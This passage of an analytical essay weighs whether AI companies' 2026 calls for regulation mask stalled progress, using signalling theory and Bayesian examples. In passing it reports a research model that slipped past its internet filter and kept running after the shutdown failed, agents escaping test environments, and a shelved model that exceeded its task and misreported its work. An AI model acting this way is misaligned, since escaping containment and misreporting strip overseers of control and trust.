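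The autumn of 2024 is a better test, because OpenAI already knew that Orion had missed its target. If companies ask for regulation when they expect progress to stall, OpenAI should have asked for it then. Instead, Altman denied that progress had hit a wall, and after the model went on sale, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state laws.

The reply works for 2026 only if disappointing models follow the calls fairly soon. Without a deadline, no good model could count against the claim, because believers could always say the stall was still coming. Orion suggests a reasonable deadline of about five months, since OpenAI released it that long after the disappointing first round of training. If Anthropic's June report was an early excuse, the company's weak models should have started to appear by November. That month it released Claude Fable 5.2, which did about twice as well on paid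 freelance work as its Opus 5.5.

For the September calls, the same five months end in February 2027, so it is too early to rule out that executives saw a stall coming. At Anthropic, they would have had to expect it before it showed up in the company's results, because METR was examining internal data both before and after Amodei's essay. Altman, Musk and Hassabis joined in on the same day, so either four companies foresaw a stall at about the same time or some of them had a different reason.

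Executives might also foresee a stall several years away, perhaps because they expect to run out of data or electricity. Laws take years to pass, so they would have reason to start asking for them early. But they would then want limits that last for years, and Amodei has proposed waits of two or three months. They would also be wary of signing contracts they can't cancel for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power.

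One of the three futures in Anthropic's June report is a stall in progress, which might happen because larger training runs stop paying off, because good research judgement requires a new idea, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thought this unlikely and wrote, "We have not yet seen that curve bend." If progress does slow, anyone who doubts that safety is the reason can start with the other causes listed in the report.

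## What would distinguish a cover story from sincere worry?

A chief executive who is hiding a stall and one who is frightened of the next model could give the same speech. The timing of the speeches doesn't help much to tell them apart either, because there have been so few. The companies' actions are more useful evidence, since some actions would do much more harm to a company hiding a stall than to one that is still making progress.

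### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, works out how much a listener can learn from such statements. In their model, an expert knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, and the two want slightly different decisions. The decision-maker knows that their preferences differ and allows for it.

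Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger is great, while an AI company that knows the true danger wants them 1 point stricter. If the government believed any number the company gave, the company would exaggerate, so the government can't believe exact numbers. But it can believe the company if the company says only whether the danger is below or above 3. The government would then set strictness at 1.5 or 6.5, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 3, the company wants a strictness of 4, which is equally far from both. When the danger is lower, the company prefers 1.5, and when it is higher, the company prefers 6.5, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted rules at least 2.5 points stricter than the government did, the government could learn nothing from what the company said.

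A company that wanted a slowdown as an excuse would want one no matter how great or small the danger was, so the government couldn't learn anything about the danger from its warnings. The government also couldn't conclude from them that the company was hiding something, because a worried company would give the same warnings.

Warnings about AI can displease a company's own investors. Some of Anthropic's wanted Amodei to tone his down, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Proposing new laws is less risky. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* concludes that AI companies can make sweeping proposals that they know will probably fail, and still claim to have warned the government. Four days after Amodei's September essay, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that nobody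 involved had named a model that would arrive later because of the essay.

### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when an action is better evidence than words. Employers can see applicants' schooling but not their productivity. In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. The more productive workers find schooling easier, so a unit of it costs them 0.5, compared with 1 for the less productive workers.

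Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the schooling would have 0.5 left after paying for it, so they would do better to take the lower wage of 1. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left, so the schooling would be worth it. Employers can then tell the two apart, even if the schooling teaches nothing useful.

An action is a good signal of sincerity if it hurts a pretender more than an honest person. A training pause is therefore a poor way for a lab to disprove the claim that it is hiding a stall. A lab with a much better model in training loses months of sales by pausing, while a lab whose models have stopped improving loses very little. Giving evaluators access is a better signal, because a lab hiding a stall risks exposure, while one that is improving mainly risks embarrassment and the loss of some trade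 secrets.

The action also has to be voluntary. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says it doesn't always. He adds that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

### A worked example

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. If the observation has a probability of 0.5 under one explanation and 0.1 under the other, the ratio is 5. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now think the first is five times as likely as the second.

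The numbers in the next table are invented to show the method. In the example, an AI company calls for regulation. It could be hiding stalled progress, seeking a commercial advantage, or sincerely worried, and these explanations start out equally likely. The call is equally probable under all three, so it doesn't change their probabilities. The company then opens itself to outside evaluators. Later, news comes out that it is considering a faster release of its next model.

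| | Masking | Commercial advantage | Sincere worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, and after the public call | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| *Probability of opening up to evaluators* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| After it opens up | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| *Probability of weighing a faster release* | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| After the news of the release | 3% | 62% | 34% |

The last row comes from multiplying the two probabilities in each column, which gives 0.01, 0.18 and 0.10, and dividing each result by their total of 0.29. The final observation counts against masking because a stalled company has little to release. But it also counts against sincere worry, which falls from 56 per cent to 34. Evidence against the masking claim therefore doesn't always make a company look more sincere, and can make it look less so.

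The result also depends on the starting point. Someone who began 80 per cent sure of masking, and divided the rest equally among the other explanations, would end up at 22 per cent. That is a large drop, but they could still reasonably keep watching the company.

The table presents the explanations as alternatives, but an executive can fear the next model, look forward to selling it and feel relieved when it is late. The percentages are therefore best read as the chance that each motive is the main one.

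It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If someone treated Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators and the evaluators' arrival as separate observations, each with the probabilities in the table, the probability of sincere worry would rise from 34 per cent to 48 per cent. But a company that has publicly promised access will usually provide it, so the two together are only slightly stronger evidence than the arrival alone.

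### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added about a fifth to the computing power used by the monitored models.

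A stalled company would have lost little by pausing in August, but OpenAI's next release shows that the pause wasn't hiding a stall, whatever its purpose. On 1 September the journalist Seetharaman reported that OpenAI's internal tests showed its next model, Astra, to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best public model. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for Sol. These are the company's own figures, but customers could soon try the model for themselves, and the UK AI Security Institute later found that Astra could break into a practice network that Sol had failed to break into.

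OpenAI may still have had reasons besides caution. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had talked at a staff meeting about a joint pause with competitors. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause in training could have eased that shortage.

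OpenAI was also losing safety staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) named four senior people who had recently left, including the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more researchers would have left without the pause. Sincere worry and a wish to keep good employees are both plausible reasons for the pause, and either could apply even if progress had not stalled.

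Anthropic's behaviour in the same month is harder to fit with the masking claim. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its hacking ability. A week later, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its own most capable models as long as it kept to the safeguards in its risk report. If Anthropic had wanted an excuse for stalled progress, it could have cited safety, as its main competitor had just done. In February, Anthropic had also softened an earlier commitment to pause if it discovered certain capabilities in its models. That counts against masking too, since a company hiding a stall would want to keep such a commitment. But it also counts somewhat against sincere worry, much like the faster release in the worked example.

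OpenAI's second pause followed another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that on 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in its internet filtering and used it to consult an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for over two more hours until someone stopped it manually. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI also abandoned the run that produced the escaped model and planned to start again.

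An 11-day break is too short to hide a year without progress, and a company inventing an excuse would probably not choose one in which its own off switch failed. If the escapes were a cover story, they also led to a lawsuit, which California filed against OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments.

Still, two pauses are not twice as much evidence of sincerity as one, because both were responses to embarrassing security failures, and by September the Senate was investigating the first. A company that cared only about its legal bills might also have paused. A defender of the masking claim would do better to cite the larger training runs for later versions of Astra, which OpenAI held back for more than two weeks. Outsiders know much less about what those runs would have produced.

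### The shelved model

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI said the model had fallen short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The masking claim could apply here, because GPT-6.1 may simply have been a disappointment.

Reports of what GPT-6.1 could do therefore matter. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that it was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) similarly mentions more complex tasks with less assistance. But both articles relay the same Wall Street Journal story, so they count as one piece of evidence, and "expected" may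 mean only that OpenAI had hoped for a major improvement. Nobody outside the company seems to have published test results for the model.

OpenAI gave a specific reason. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting what it had done. A company that sells agents to businesses would not want to admit this just before its annual developer conference. If the model had merely been weak, OpenAI could have released it under a modest name, as it did with Orion.

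GPT-6.1's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived seven weeks later. According to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, it scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The gain in score is modest, so GPT-6.1 may well have been only a small improvement. But a stalled research programme would be unlikely to produce such a large fall in cost.

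A company interested only in sales might also shelve an agent that exceeds its instructions and then hides what it did, because that agent is a bad product. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 therefore doesn't prove sincere worry either. Until somebody publishes the model's scores, the cancellation should barely change anyone's view of whether AI companies call for regulation to hide stalled progress.

### Evaluators and a possible release

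METR's evaluators started work at Anthropic on 12 August, exactly a month before Amodei proposed that every frontier developer should admit evaluators. This is the best evidence that Anthropic wasn't hiding a stall, even though METR's access was limited and a stalled company might have risked that more readily than full access.

OpenAI has given outsiders less revealing access. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of OpenAI's model by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. But the model was about to go on sale, and millions of customers would have found out anyway if it was no better than the last one, so a stalled company would risk little by allowing such tests. The same test of sincerity therefore gives a strong result for Anthropic, a weak one for OpenAI and none for xAI, since Musk committed the company to nothing.

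A week after Amodei's essay, Anthropic seemed to be acting less cautiously. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on three sources, said that the company was considering releasing a new model to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra. Astra had about 13 per cent of the business spending on AI tracked by the expenses company Ramp, and Claude Fable had about 8 per cent. On OpenRouter, a service that developers use to reach many models, spending on OpenAI's models had overtaken spending on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

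This fits commercial advantage best, as in the worked example, but the real evidence is weaker than the evidence in that invented case. Reuters didn't report that Anthropic had brought any release date forward, and one of the sources said the company was still evaluating the model's safety. Amodei could also reply that he had asked everybody to slow down, not offered to do it alone and lose customers, and that releasing a finished model is different from training a stronger one. But revenue from each release helps pay for the next round of training.

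The report counts much more strongly against the masking claim, because a company can't counter a competitor with a model it doesn't have. The sources might have been bluffing to reassure investors before the share sale, but Anthropic did release a much better model, Fable 5.2, in November.

### Lobbying

A company's lobbying on the wording of bills is better evidence than its essays about what Congress should do one day, because the wording it seeks shows which government powers it would accept. A company hiding a stall would want governments to order delays and would resist inspection. One seeking commercial advantage would want rules that are expensive for its competitors, along with protection from lawsuits and stricter state laws. A sincerely worried company would accept rules that bind it even when they don't benefit it.

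OpenAI seems to have acted mostly from commercial motives, including when it opposed SB 1047 and tried to have state AI laws overridden. It doesn't object to state politics in general, though. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Axios that OpenAI was taking its ideas for sharing the gains from AI to the states because the ideas had a better chance there.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That was only about half a day of Anthropic's revenue at the time, so the donation is not strong evidence of sincere worry. The confidential bill it circulated in October seemed to serve its commercial interests. Amodei's November plan was stricter, but it followed an angry reaction to the leak, so it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic wanted all along.

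None of this looks like an attempt to hide stalled progress, because the draft bill made models hard to block. A better test will come if Congress gets close to passing a law. Negotiators might then offer to drop the embedded evaluators but keep the waiting period, and a company that eagerly accepted would deserve more suspicion.

### Private records from before there was anything to hide

Old private messages can show whether a worry existed before it became useful. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, later sued the company over its turn towards profit, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' early emails public.

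In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project" for AI and added that they would obviously "aggressively support all regulation". That March, he had called on his blog for governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI.

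Altman had no models then, so he had no stalled progress to hide. The emails are good evidence that he didn't invent the case for regulation in 2023 or 2026. But they are weaker evidence that he believed it, because he was writing to a very rich man who was known to fear AI and whose support he wanted. Lawyers on both sides also chose which messages to put forward. And an old worry can still become a convenient excuse, which is the weak version of the masking claim.

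The emails also show that rivalry with Google was part of the plan from the beginning. A diary that came out in the same case shows that in 2017 Greg Brockman, another founder, was thinking about OpenAI's mission, how to get free of Musk and what would make him a billionaire. Together, the emails and the diary show several motives rather than one.

Most of Amodei's early record on AI safety is published. In 2016, while working at Google, he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes how an AI system could cause accidents by pursuing a badly specified goal. Its main example is a cleaning robot, which is far less dangerous than swarms of agents taking over the internet, but the paper shows that he was working on AI safety long before he had a company to protect.

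### Warnings from people without a stake

Warnings from AI executives would look much more suspicious if no one else thought AI was dangerous. In a 1951 lecture, decades before anyone could profit from saying so, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made today's models possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him and has spent most of his career at a university, signed an open letter that year asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

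Less famous researchers are worried too. In a survey of 2,778 of them in late 2023, the median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 5 per cent. Many respondents work for companies, and the others may still get much of their information from the labs, so their answers are not 2,778 independent pieces of evidence.

Other people without a stake disagree. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. If they are right, the executives' warnings are exaggerated but could still be sincere.

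Some campaigners want far more than the companies have asked for. Anthony Aguirre has a cause to promote as head of the Future of Life Institute, but he has no shares to sell. He told Axios in August that a temporary pause by one company wouldn't be enough and that governments should immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems.

These warnings make sincere worry a more reasonable starting assumption, because many well-informed people hold the same view without having stalled progress to hide. The worked example's one-in-three starting probability for masking may therefore have been too high. The warnings still can't show what Altman or Amodei privately thinks.

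### What would support the masking claim

The best evidence of a cover story would be internal evaluations from the summer of 2026 that showed flat results while executives were warning of rapid progress. If, again using invented numbers, such results had a probability of 0.9 when a company is masking a stall and 0.05 when it isn't, finding them would raise the probability of masking from 3 per cent to about 36 per cent. A reader who thinks the claim improbable today should be willing to change their mind that much if such results appear.

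Such documents could become public through lawsuits. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Amodei's call has already helped to trigger an antitrust suit, and the Musk case showed that courts can make companies hand over internal messages. Messages in which executives discussed how to explain a disappointing model would be more damaging than the test scores because they would also show the motive.

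Outside testers might also find evidence of a stall if they looked for hidden progress and found none. They would need to run the unreleased models themselves, which METR didn't do at Anthropic. One disappointing model wouldn't be enough, as Orion showed. But if testers found over a year that each new internal model was no better than the one already on sale, the company would have stalled.

Finally, a company might ask for a pause while refusing inspection. By December 2026 no frontier developer had clearly done this. Musk came closest, by backing a slowdown without opening xAI to evaluators. If he demanded a binding pause, turned evaluators away and released no better model for a year, the masking claim would explain his behaviour well.
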